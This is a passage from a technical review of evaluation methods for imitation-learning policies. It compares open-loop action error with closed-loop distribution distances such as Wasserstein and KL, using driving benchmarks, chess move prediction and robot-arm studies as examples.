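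All of these scores describe the policy only in states that people reached. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse the policy can do once it acts. This bound is the source of the T²ε growth in mistakes over a task of T steps.

For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the derivation goes as follows. Let εₜ be the chance that the policy errs at step t in the states the expert reaches there. An open-loop test measures ε, the average of these chances. Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same states as the expert, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. In the worst case, that step and every later one are wrong, which makes T − t + 1 mistakes. The expected total is therefore at most

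Σ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ εₜ = T × Tε = T²ε.

For the junction approach, with 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the average therefore lies between 0.1 and 10 mistakes. It reaches 10 only if the policy never recovers and all the errors behind the 0.001 rate fall on the first decision, so that it gets that decision wrong one time in ten and makes 100 mistakes when it does. If it never recovers but is equally likely to err at any step, the average is at most 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5.

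An evaluator can partly distinguish these cases by reporting error separately for each step, since early errors can do more damage. The recordings can't show whether the policy recovers.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth need not occur for cloned policies trained to minimise cross-entropy, also called log-loss. In the standard analysis, for a task with up to one point of reward per step, the shortfall from the expert's return can grow in proportion to T²/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their analysis considers whole trajectories instead of single steps and gives T/n. A task twice as long then needs twice as many demonstrations for the same shortfall, instead of four times as many.

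The better result requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, a network capable of representing that expert, and the same network at every step. Foster and colleagues prove that if the expert varies, as human drivers do, quadratic growth is again unavoidable in the worst case, though it can be avoided when mistakes are easy to recover from. Their result concerns how many demonstrations a learner needs. An evaluator still can't multiply a measured error rate by T and treat the answer as a forecast, because the original bound is tight in some tasks with only three states.

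### Prediction error as a guide to driving

Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 models in CARLA to predict steering angles from camera images, varying the data, network and training method. They then let each model steer in the simulator, with the expert controlling the speed, and compared its success rate with its open-loop prediction error. The table gives the strength of the correlation in the unfamiliar town for the half of the models with the lower prediction error. A value of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

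| Error measure | Test images | Correlation with success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error | Front camera, with disturbances to the steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Front and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |

Changing the test situations helped more than changing the error formula. The side cameras point 30 degrees away from the direction of travel, so their images resemble what a car would see if it had turned off course. A model that predicts well on these images has shown some ability to recover. Weighting errors by speed did not improve on absolute error, even though a mistake at high speed takes the car further off its path.

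Two of the models had similar prediction errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed made a brief, large steering error in a turn, which barely affected its average error.

Averages hide this kind of failure because most driving is easy. Codevilla and colleagues also scored existing models on real dashboard-camera recordings, where the models had to choose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. The weakest model chose correctly 78.0% of the time and the strongest 83.3%. On straight road they were almost equal, at 90.0% and 90.4%, but in turns they scored 32.4% and 50.7%. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that training a model for average accuracy may also make it imitate common cases more precisely at the expense of rare, difficult ones. An evaluator should therefore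 report results for turns, stops and other important situations separately.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) found a basic problem with nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings on which many teams compared their planners. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, they built a small network that received only the car's own motion, such as its past path and speed. It had no camera images or laser measurements, so it couldn't detect a pedestrian or a red light, yet its average displacement error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used sensor data about the road.

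A policy that ignores its surroundings can score well on an open-loop test because a car's next few seconds usually continue its last few. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that more elaborate planners also relied mainly on the car's speed, acceleration and heading when given them, and so made less use of their sensors. A simple baseline that ignores the surroundings is therefore a useful check on any open-loop test. If it scores as well as the policies under test, the test does little to show whether they respond to traffic.

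On another benchmark, nuPlan, open-loop and closed-loop tests ranked planners in nearly opposite orders. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) scored each planner from 0 to 100 on both. The open-loop score measures how closely the planner matches the human's path and direction over eight seconds. The closed-loop score combines safety, progress and comfort while the planner drives among replayed traffic.

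| Planner | How it works | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Open | Small network given the route and the car's own motion | 86 | 50 |
| Urban Driver | Larger network given the whole scene | 82 | 53 |
| PlanCNN | Network not given the car's own motion | 64 | 73 |
| IDM | Rules for following a lane and the vehicle ahead | 38 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 rule-based proposals and picks the best | 42 | 93 |
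| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with a learned correction after two seconds | 84 | 93 |

In one scenario, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), then over twenty years old, took a different lane from the human and stayed safely on the road, so it got a poor open-loop score and a good closed-loop one. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but when it drove, its errors accumulated until it left the road.

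In the last two rows, PDM-Hybrid's learned correction doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but had no effect on the driving. The correction changes only the part of each plan after the first two seconds, and the simulator's controller doesn't use that part.

The closed-loop scores are also biased. PDM-Closed chooses between proposals using a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's, so it scores 93 partly because it was built for the test. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage when the surrounding vehicles react, because those vehicles follow a similar model. This advantage can't explain the results in the table, where the surrounding vehicles only replay their recorded movements.

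### Comparing versions of one design

Since then, researchers have asked whether prediction error is more reliable when the policies being compared differ only in scale. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained one design on between 10,000 and 4 million demonstrations. Each tenfold increase in data cut the average displacement error by about 35%. In closed loop, efficiency and navigation scores rose steadily, while safety and comfort scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly from a point between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The researchers suggest that once a path is nearly right, small corrections rarely affect safety. Their closed-loop test had only 100 scenarios, compared with 1,300 for the open-loop test, and the two were not fully aligned.

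Baniodeh and colleagues found a closer relationship between prediction error and driving performance. They trained models on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, increasing network size and the amount of training together. Displacement error fell along with cross-entropy. They then adapted the models to follow a route and let them drive in 30-second simulations, where failures also fell steadily with scale. They argue that earlier studies found a mismatch because those studies compared planners that differed in architecture and training objective as well as accuracy.

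However, the researchers' definition of failure makes agreement with the open-loop loss more likely. They counted a drive as failed if the policy caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human. The two progress conditions measure closeness to the human, as the open-loop loss does. The researchers also adjusted every model to be about equally assertive before the test, a step that a simple comparison of losses would omit.

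Together, the two studies support using open-loop loss to choose between larger and smaller versions of one design. They give much less support for using it to choose between different designs or to decide whether any version is safe enough.

A model's absolute performance can still be poor when its open-loop results look excellent. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading driving models on ordinary turns. Four of the models planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully on recorded frames from NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks four-second plans against rules instead of measuring their distance from the human's path. In photorealistic simulators, the same models completed 9% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient.

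The researchers traced many of these failures to small errors in the car's direction. For one model, they measured how often the point it planned to reach in two seconds was outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path. Inside junctions, this happened on 2–3% of frames when the car was in the human's recorded position, and on 12% when the model had driven there itself. They also took 71 failed turns by several models and rotated each plan to cancel the car's current error in direction. The car then completed 36 of the turns. When they instead rotated the plans by the same angle in a random direction, the car completed only 3. This is the growth in error that Ross and Bagnell described.

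### Predicting human moves in chess

Matching recorded actions makes more sense when the model is meant to predict what people do. Chess programs have long been far stronger than people, but a coaching tool may need to show a learner the move that someone at their level would probably make. The model then predicts moves in positions that people reached, and its predictions don't affect which positions it sees next.

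*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia for this purpose, with a separate network for each range of player ratings. The usual score is move-matching accuracy, which is top-k accuracy with k = 1. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues compared Maia and its successors on 884,049 positions from online blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes.

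| Model | Moves matched |
| --- | --- |
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2, one network for all ratings | 52.0% |
| Allie, given the full sequence of moves | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, given the current and seven previous positions | 57.1% |

A score of 57.1% is better than it may seem. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that the ceiling for amateur games is far below 100%, because even the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position. Nobody knows the exact ceiling, so an evaluator can tell which of two models predicts better but not how close either is to the ceiling.

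Accuracy also depends only on a model's top move, not on the probabilities it gives to each move. Suppose 60% of players in some position choose move A and 40% choose move B. One model gives these moves their true probabilities, and another gives A 99% and B 1%. Both models have A as their top move, so both are 60% accurate. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) also reports expected accuracy, which is the average probability a model gives to the human's move. This measure wrongly ranks the second, overconfident model higher, with a score of 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60, while the first model scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

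Cross-entropy ranks the models correctly, at 0.67 for the accurate model and 1.85 for the overconfident one. Chess researchers often report it as *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy. The accurate model has a perplexity of about 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely moves. *Learning to Imitate with Less* reports both perplexity and accuracy, and warns that accuracy can understate improvements in prediction quality.

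Percentages from different test sets are not comparable. *Otter* (2026) reports matching 55.23% of moves and compares this with a published 53.25% for Maia-2, but Maia-2 scored 52.0% on the blitz positions in the table. The choice of positions can also leave a kind of behaviour untested. The blitz test excludes all positions after either player first has less than 30 seconds left, because moves under time pressure are harder to predict. Maia-3's training data excludes those moves too.

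Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, included the positions that are usually excluded. Their model receives the players' remaining time and recent pace. They tested it and Maia-3 on games played after both models' training data was collected. With the usual exclusions, their model matched 57.88% of moves and Maia-3 matched 57.46%. On all positions, including those from faster games, the figures were 56.79% and 55.45%. When players had less than 5% of their starting time left, the new model was almost five percentage points ahead.

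The two models differ in more than their access to the clock, so Dziwniel and Lu also trained a pair of smaller networks that were nearly identical except that one received no information about time. Access to the clock improved accuracy by only 0.73 points overall and by 2.45 points when time was nearly gone. It had a clearer effect on the quality of the networks' moves. The average human move was 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) worse than a chess engine's best move when players had plenty of time, and 136 centipawns worse when they had almost none. With almost no time left, moves sampled from the network without a clock were 14.9 centipawns better than the human moves, while those from the network with a clock were within about 1.4 centipawns of them.

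When people were short of time, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. In the same positions, the network with a clock input blundered on 11.4% and the one without on 9.5%. When the researchers changed the clock input to show plenty of time, the first network's blunder rate in those positions fell to 9.0%, which shows that it was responding to the clock and not just to the kinds of position that arise late in a game.

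A network that plays steadily when people panic is a poor imitation for someone who wants a human-like sparring partner, and an overall accuracy difference of 0.73 points barely reflects this flaw. Even these measurements are open-loop, since every position came from a game between people. Dziwniel and Lu have not yet tested whether human opponents find the model's play more realistic.

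## Comparing the behaviour that results when the policy acts

An evaluator can let the policy act, record the states it reaches, and measure how much they differ from the states people reach. This requires a simulator or a real machine, but no reward function.

### From visits to returns

A policy's *occupancy distribution* describes how often it visits each state, or each state-action pair. If the commuter spends 12 seconds at the junction and is stopped at the line for 2 of them, the stopped state has an occupancy of 2 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.17.

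Theorists usually give earlier steps more weight. They choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and weight step t by γᵗ, counting from t = 0. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, define the occupancy of state s and action a as

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × (probability of state s and action a at step t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies add up to 1. If γ is 0.99, the weights add up to 1 ÷ (1 − γ) = 100, so the task is in effect about 100 steps long. With rewards discounted in the same way,

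expected return = Σ ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) ÷ (1 − γ).

Two policies with the same occupancy distribution have the same expected return under every reward that depends on the state and action, including rewards nobody has specified. Evaluators can therefore check whether the distributions match when they have no reward function.

Real policies match only approximately, so the evaluator needs to know how much a mismatch could cost. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The expert's advantage is greatest if the reward is 1 for everything the expert does more often than the policy, and 0 for everything else. The sum is then the expert's total excess of visits, which is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with nothing in common. So

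gap in return ≤ total variation distance ÷ (1 − γ).

For example, the commuter might spend 5% of her time waiting for cyclists, while the policy spends that 5% driving on and otherwise matches her. The total variation distance is 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the policy's return is at most 5 points below hers, out of a possible 100, whatever the reward is.

Comparing actions in the expert's states gives a weaker guarantee than comparing occupancy distributions. When ε measures the average difference in action probabilities, Xu and colleagues bound the return gap by a multiple of √ε ÷ (1 − γ)², the discounted counterpart of the T² growth in errors. When ε measures the difference between occupancy distributions, the bound is a multiple of √ε ÷ (1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, √ε is multiplied by 10,000 in the first bound and by 100 in the second. The second bound divides by 1 − γ only once because the occupancy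 distribution already includes the effects of drift.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the human and the policy to act in the same environment, with the same starting situations and the same response to each action. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) notes that policies and occupancy distributions correspond one to one within a single environment. This correspondence doesn't hold across different environments. Suppose the simulator's brakes are weaker than the commuter's. A policy that pressed the pedal exactly as she does would stop too late and score worse in the comparison. A policy that pressed harder could reproduce her speeds and positions exactly, but it would stop too early on a real road.

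Other road users are also part of the environment. Replayed cars don't respond to the policy as real drivers responded to the commuter, so some of the measured distance between the policy's behaviour and the commuter's may come from the traffic. Partners who adapt strategically to the policy's habits violate the assumption of a fixed environment more seriously, because their behaviour changes with the policy.

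The guarantee also covers only rewards that depend on what the evaluator recorded. In the earlier example, if the records omit the brake light, the clone that can't see the light matches the human's distribution perfectly even though it is wrong half the time.

Even a perfect match of occupancies equalises only averages. One driver might spend a second over the line on every approach, and another ten seconds on every tenth approach. Their occupancies are the same, but a cyclist would probably notice the second driver more. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) instead matches the whole distribution of returns, using a set of candidate rewards that includes the unknown one. An evaluator can do something similar by totalling the time over the line in each drive and comparing the distribution of totals between people and policy.

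Matching the expert's behaviour also doesn't explain it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that matching constrains where the policy goes but doesn't determine the long-run value of each action. A policy that matches the expert at a junction might not do so after the council rebuilds it.

### The Wasserstein distance

Total variation distance is hard to measure from recordings. A speed of 10.00 metres per second is a different state from 10.01, so two sets of drives by the same person may have no states in common, which gives a distance of 1. Grouping speeds into bins helps, but the measured distance then depends on the bin width.

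The *Wasserstein distance* accounts for how far apart the states are. In *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020) explain it by comparison with moving earth. The policy's states are piles of earth, the expert's states are holes, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the earth must travel to fill the holes.

Suppose the commuter pulls away from the junction at 8, 10 and then 12 metres per second. For a single feature such as speed, sorting both lists and pairing their values in order gives the smallest total distance.

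| Agent's speeds | Error in the mean | Wasserstein distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9, 11, 13 | 1 | (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 1 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0 | (2 + 0 + 2) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33 |
| 12, 10, 8 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that always drives at 10 has the right mean speed, but its speed never varies, and it gets a larger distance than the agent that is slightly too fast throughout.

The last agent brakes where the commuter accelerates, yet its distance is 0 because the calculation doesn't take the order of the speeds into account. Adding a feature can make the distance reflect this difference. If the evaluator also records acceleration, which is +2 at each of the commuter's moments and −2 at each of the agent's, every pair is 4 apart, so the distance is 4 before any scaling. Adding the car's position would also help, since the commuter is slow near the line and the agent is slow beyond it.

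The Wasserstein distance is also the largest gap in average reward between the human and the agent under any reward function that changes by at most 1 when the state changes by one unit. For the agent at 9, 11 and 13, a reward equal to the speed gives a gap of 11 − 10 = 1. For the agent that is always at 10, the largest gap comes from a reward equal to the absolute difference between the speed and 10, which gives the human an average of 1.33 and the agent 0.

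For these rewards, the gap in return is at most the Wasserstein distance divided by 1 − γ. Evaluators usually weight every recorded step equally, and the gap over T steps is then at most T times the distance. A reward that is five times as steep can produce a gap five times as large.

A collision penalty isn't smooth. Missing a cyclist by a centimetre and touching her are nearly the same state, but any sensible reward function would give them very different values. A small Wasserstein distance is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the evaluator has to count collisions separately.

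### Measuring whole drives

Another way to keep the order is to compare distributions over entire drives instead of single moments. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) measures imitation this way, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence among other measures. The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is the average of ln(p ÷ q) over outcomes drawn from p.

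The probability of a whole drive is the product of the probabilities of the driver's actions and of the environment's responses. The responses have the same probabilities for the human and the policy, so they cancel in the ratio, leaving only the actions. The divergence is therefore the cross-entropy of the previous section, summed over the drive, minus a constant that measures how unpredictable the human's own choices are. An evaluator can rank policies by this divergence without any rollouts.

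A small divergence per step gives only a loose guarantee. If the divergence is 0.001 per step over 100 steps, the total is 0.1. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance between the distributions of drives to √(0.1 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.22. On a task worth up to 100 points, the policy could therefore score up to about 22 points below the expert. In rollouts, it may stay much closer to the expert than that because it recovers from most of its errors.

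### Running the comparison

The evaluator should start each rollout from the first state of a held-out human drive and run it for the same length of time. Otherwise the rollouts may differ from the human drives only because the policy had busier junctions to cross.

The features determine which differences the distance can detect. Speed, distance to the line, the gap to the nearest vehicle and acceleration would be a reasonable start for the junction. They also need a common scale. If the gap typically varies by 20 metres and the steering angle by 0.02 radians, a typical difference in the gap counts a thousand times as much as one in steering. Dadashi and colleagues divide each feature by its standard deviation in the expert's data. When they trained agents without this step, performance dropped significantly on all but one of their simulated tasks.

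Equal weighting is still a choice about what matters. An evaluator who cares more about the gap to cyclists than about steering can give the gap more weight, but should set the weights before looking at any policy's score.

Straight-line distance between features can also mislead. Two cars on either side of a barrier may be a metre apart but several minutes' drive from each other. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) learns a distance that reflects how the environment moves from state to state. With a single expert recording, its agents imitated better than those trained with other distances. This result supports using a learned distance for training, but using one for scoring adds another model that could be wrong.

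A raw distance means little by itself, because even two sets of drives by the same people differ. The evaluator should therefore split the human drives into two halves at random, compute the distance between the halves, and repeat this for many splits. The result is the *noise floor*. If one half of the commuter's data gave speeds of 8, 10 and 12 and the other gave 8, 11 and 12, the floor would be 0.33, and the agent that always drives at 10 would be four times as far from the first half as the second half is. (A real test would need far more than three moments.)

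The comparison is fair only if the policy's sample is as large as each human half, since small samples are further apart than large ones. As with held-out data, the split should depend on whom the policy is meant to represent. If it should represent commuters in general, no person should appear in both halves, which usually gives a higher floor.

A policy at the noise floor can't be distinguished from people using this much data and these features, but more data or different features might reveal a difference. Adding features raises the floor, which makes it easier to reach, because samples in many dimensions are far apart even when they come from the same source. In the worst case, halving the floor takes about four times as much data with two features and about a thousand times as much with ten. A distance well below the floor is suspicious, because a policy that replays its training drives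 has a distance of 0 from them. This is one reason to use held-out data.

*Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) trained an agent to play a shooting game from recordings, then tracked its position for 100 minutes. The study divided the game map into a 60 × 60 grid, counted the time spent in each square, and computed the Wasserstein distance between pairs of the resulting position maps. The agents followed human routes more closely than the game's built-in bot did. The agent trained on online matches was closest to the online players, and the version fine-tuned on a separate, cleaner set of recordings was closest to that set. The measure could therefore be used to identify which group of players an agent had copied, but it does not capture aiming or timing.

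### Choosing another distance

The main alternatives are the *f-divergences*, which compare the probabilities of each state or action under the two distributions. They include total variation, the KL divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint and is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

They can disagree sharply. In the earlier obstacle example, human drivers pass 2 metres to the left of the obstacle half the time and 2 metres to the right the other half. One policy always passes on the left, while another passes on each side 45% of the time and drives into the middle of the obstacle the other 10%.

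| Measure | Always passes on the left | Hits the obstacle one time in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL, averaged over human choices | infinite | 0.11 |
| KL, averaged over the policy's choices | 0.69 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Total variation | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Wasserstein | 2.0 m | 0.2 m |

Averaging over human choices gives a policy a worse score when it leaves out something people do, which is a reason to use this version for a simulator that needs the full variety of drivers. If the average is over the policy's choices instead, the score worsens when the policy does something people never do, which is a reason to use it for a car's planner. Only this second version ranks the crashing policy last. The other measures count the crashes as a small error because they are rare.

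The choice of divergence also affects training. According to *f-GAIL* (2020), behavioural cloning minimises one KL divergence, a later method minimises the reverse, and Ho and Ermon's method minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the paper's motivating experiment, policies trained with fixed divergences earned 30% to 70% of the expert's return, while a method that learned its own divergence earned 80% to 95%.

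F-divergences, such as total variation distance, don't measure how far apart non-overlapping distributions are. If the human always stops exactly at the line, a policy that always stops a centimetre past it and one that always stops ten metres past it both have a total variation distance of 1 from the human. Their Wasserstein distances are 0.01 and 10 metres. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes this argument for preferring the Wasserstein distance in the related problem of comparing a learned model of an environment with the real one. Traffic researchers often avoid the problem by putting quantities into histograms and computing likelihoods from those.

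A trained classifier can estimate an f-divergence without sorting states into bins. The evaluator mixes equal numbers of human and policy states, trains a network to tell them apart, and tests it on drives left out of training. If the network classifies a state correctly with probability A, the total variation distance is at least 2A − 1, so an accuracy of 60% implies a distance of at least 0.2. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) gives the corresponding result for the log-probability score that such networks are usually trained to maximise. The best possible classifier's score is −ln 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This score is −1.39 when the two sources are identical and 0 when they never overlap.

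A trained classifier isn't the best possible one, so it gives only a lower bound on the distance, while the guarantee about returns requires an upper bound. An accuracy of 50% may mean that the policy drives like a human or that the network is too small to detect the difference. Xu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a simpler class of networks generalises from fewer samples, but a richer class is needed to keep the gap in return small. They also point out that estimating the Wasserstein distance with a network doesn't give the true distance, because no network can represent every smooth function.

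A classifier could also reach 100% accuracy just by detecting sensor noise, which logged speeds contain and simulated speeds usually don't. Applying the same noise and smoothing to both datasets should prevent this. The evaluator should also train a new classifier for the test, since adversarial methods train the policy to fool their own classifier.

The Wasserstein distance is the better default for most evaluators because it needs no training and, when there is only one feature, its unit is easy to interpret. A classifier is a useful second check, especially on images, where there is no obvious distance to use.

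### Training on the distance

The use of a Wasserstein distance as a score owes much to Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL). This method, introduced by Dadashi and colleagues, trains an agent to reduce the distance between its own states and actions and the expert's. Computing the true distance requires the whole rollout, so PWIL pairs each new state with the nearest expert state still available, then removes that expert state from the pool. This greedy pairing can overestimate the distance. In the paper's small example, it gives a total of 7, while the best pairing gives 5. The greedy total is never less than the true distance, so an agent that reduces it also lowers the upper limit on the true distance.

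"Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning" compares its method, PWIL, with DAC, a successor to Ho and Ermon's method, on six simulated control tasks, mostly walking and running. PWIL earned a higher final return than DAC on four tasks, about the same on Walker2d and a lower one on Reacher. On the humanoid task, PWIL averaged over 7,000 points after learning from a single demonstration, while an agent earns roughly 5,000 for standing up.

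PWIL also had the smaller Wasserstein distance on four tasks, but not the same four. On HalfCheetah it had a higher return than DAC at a similar distance, and on Walker2d it was closer to the expert with a similar return. The two measures never ranked the methods in opposite orders, but each showed differences that the other did not.

One variant left each expert state in the pool after use, so the agent only had to stay near some expert state, not visit all of them as often as the expert did. Performance fell significantly on three tasks. An agent scored this way could get a perfect score by standing still in a single human pose. Any measure that only checks whether each state is familiar has the same flaw.

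The researchers also trained a simulated hand to open a door from video of 25 human demonstrations, without access to the demonstrators' actions. They first trained a network to align frames from different videos, then used distances between the network's outputs to compare the agent's behaviour with the demonstrations. The agent consistently opened the door, so the approach can work from video as well as from numerical states.

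*Imitation Learning in the Low-Data Regime* (Dadashi and Hussenot, 2020), by two of the researchers behind PWIL, proposed the distance as a way to score any imitation method when the true reward is unavailable. The distance favours PWIL, which trains on an upper bound of it, just as action error favours behavioural cloning. The paper left open whether choosing policies by the distance would lead to good ones.

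### Selecting a model without its reward

Hussenot and colleagues tested that in 2021 with three algorithms: behavioural cloning, an adversarial method in the style of Ho and Ermon, and PWIL. They used nine simulated tasks. In five, a body has to walk or run, and in the other four, a robotic hand aligns a pen, moves an object, opens a door or hammers a nail. Each algorithm learned from between 11 and 20 demonstrations, with five more held out.

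For each combination of algorithm and task, they trained 500 agents, using 100 random hyperparameter configurations for each of five random seeds. They then scored the agents with several substitutes for the return.

| Substitute | What it measures | How well it selected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action error | Squared difference from the expert's actions in recorded states | Worse than state divergence, but sometimes reached 75% of the expert's score or more |
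| State divergence | Wasserstein distance between the states the agent and the expert visit | Best for all three algorithms |
| Random network distillation | How unfamiliar the agent's states are to a network trained on the expert's | Good on walking and running, weaker on the hand tasks |
| Imitation return | Total of the reward that the algorithm learned or built for itself | Usually worse than action error |

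The test simulated a practitioner who can train only 25 configurations. The researchers drew 25 of the 100 at random, used a substitute measure to choose one agent, and only then looked up its true return. They repeated this 20 times for each seed, giving 100 simulated practitioners per case.

Choosing by state divergence gave average returns similar to the demonstrator's on both groups of tasks, even when the practitioner also had to choose between the three algorithms. Choosing the algorithm by action error gave results close to those of cloning, even where cloning wasn't the best. Cloning minimises action error directly, so the measure was probably biased towards it. State divergence also helped the practitioner decide when to stop training. Measuring distances to the held-out demonstrations instead of the training ones made little difference, perhaps because the held-out sets were so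 small.

They also tried choosing hyperparameters on tasks that do have a reward and reusing them on the new task. This worked less well than state divergence, even when they used all the other tasks in the group. In one bad case, the adversarial method scored 0.06 on the humanoid with settings chosen on Hopper, a one-legged robot, compared with 1.10 with settings chosen on the humanoid itself. The expert scores 1 on this scale.

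In an appendix, Hussenot and colleagues tested the measures more directly. They checked how well each measure ranked policies and how often it placed a good policy above a poor one, counting a policy as good if it earned over 75% of the expert's return.

All of these checks rely on the return, which is missing in practice, so they show only that state divergence agrees with return on tasks that have one. The choice of experts probably strengthened that agreement. The demonstrations for walking and running came from agents trained on the task's own reward, so behaving like them was almost the same as scoring well. If the demonstrator were a commuter with bad habits, a policy could imitate them closely and still score badly. Hussenot and colleagues list poor demonstrations, partly hidden states and camera images as open problems, and driving has all three.

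The goal for a simulated road user isn't a high return, so a measure's agreement with return would prove little. An evaluator can instead test the measure by altering human data in known ways. Delaying every brake by a tenth of a second, then by half a second, should raise the distance steadily above the noise floor. If it doesn't, the features can't detect late braking. This test shows which differences the measure can detect, but not how much each should count.

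### Tests on robots since 2025

Recent studies have mostly tested measures that need no rollouts, comparing them against success rates. Robot arms are convenient for this because anyone can see whether the arm finished the job.

Error on held-out demonstrations, the usual measure, sometimes ranks policies in the wrong order. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) trained a model for a chess-playing robot on 100 simulated demonstrations. Its validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates and then more than doubled, while its success rate rose from zero to 10%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have selected a model that never succeeded. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) found a moderate rank correlation of −0.61 between squared action error and success across 27 simulated policies. But among policies that differed only in their amount of training data, those with more error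 tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.90. A version of the error that focuses on critical intervals correlated negatively with success in both cases, as a useful error measure should (−0.87 and −0.70).

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) took a more favourable view of action error as a way to decide when to stop training and to spot broken runs. It warns against using the loss itself for diffusion and flow-matching policies, which produce actions by gradually refining random noise, because that loss can rise while the actions improve. It also found failures in which the arm never started to move, and recommends reporting them separately because held-out errors can't detect them. These failures are obvious in a rollout, since the arm stays in one state throughout.

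*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) is an attempt to estimate the effects of acting without rollouts. The method compares each predicted action with the recorded one and ignores differences no larger than those between successful demonstrations in similar situations, which is a local version of the human noise floor. Larger differences reduce the score for that step. The method keeps a running product of the step scores, so an error also lowers the product at every later step. With step scores of 1, 1, 0.5, 1 and 1, the running products are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.7. If the same error comes at the last step, the average is 0.9. A plain average of the step scores is 0.9 in both cases.

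On eight simulated two-armed tasks, Kim and colleagues used ten held-out demonstrations to rank saved versions of each policy. The rank correlation with success was 0.83 for their method, 0.52 for validation loss and −0.22 for squared action error. They also disturbed a trained policy in two ways that changed its squared error almost equally. Slight noise throughout lowered the policy's success rate by 4 percentage points and their method's score by 1.4%. Stronger noise at the delicate moments lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points and the score by 52.7%.

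Their method also ranked policies well in 1,800 trials on a real robot arm, but it depends on settings chosen for each task. In simulation, the average correlation across all sets of reference data was 0.80, and it fell to 0.69 when every task shared the same settings. Kim and colleagues caution that the score can't be used to tell whether a policy would recover from an error, and that the chosen policy still needs real trials.

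The broadest and most discouraging test is in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026). Abbas, Jain and colleagues evaluated 281 policies in about 1,700 trials of a robotic hand that had to grasp a network cable's connector and plug it in. They computed 67 measures on held-out recordings, including distances between distributions. Only five reliably tracked success at plugging in, and only within one family of policies, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.80. All five measured how smooth and direct the predicted motion was, not how closely it matched the human's. No measure predicted whether the hand would grasp the connector, plausibly because grasps fail at first contact, which a replayed recording can't reproduce.

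None of this contradicts Hussenot and colleagues, because distances computed on recorded observations are still open-loop. But it leaves their experiments on simulated tasks as the main evidence for choosing policies by the states they reach.

Some robotics teams already use a closed-loop distance for the narrower purpose of detecting failures. *ARMADA* (2025) compares a robot's rollout with human demonstrations, using the earth-moving calculation on camera images that a network has converted into numbers. *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (2026) uses the distance to the nearest demonstration and lists its tolerance of shifts in timing as an advantage, which is sensible for an alarm that shouldn't go off whenever the robot pauses. The distance to the nearest demonstration would be too lax a score for imitation, because a robot that always copied the same demonstration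 would have a distance near 0, however varied the human demonstrations were.

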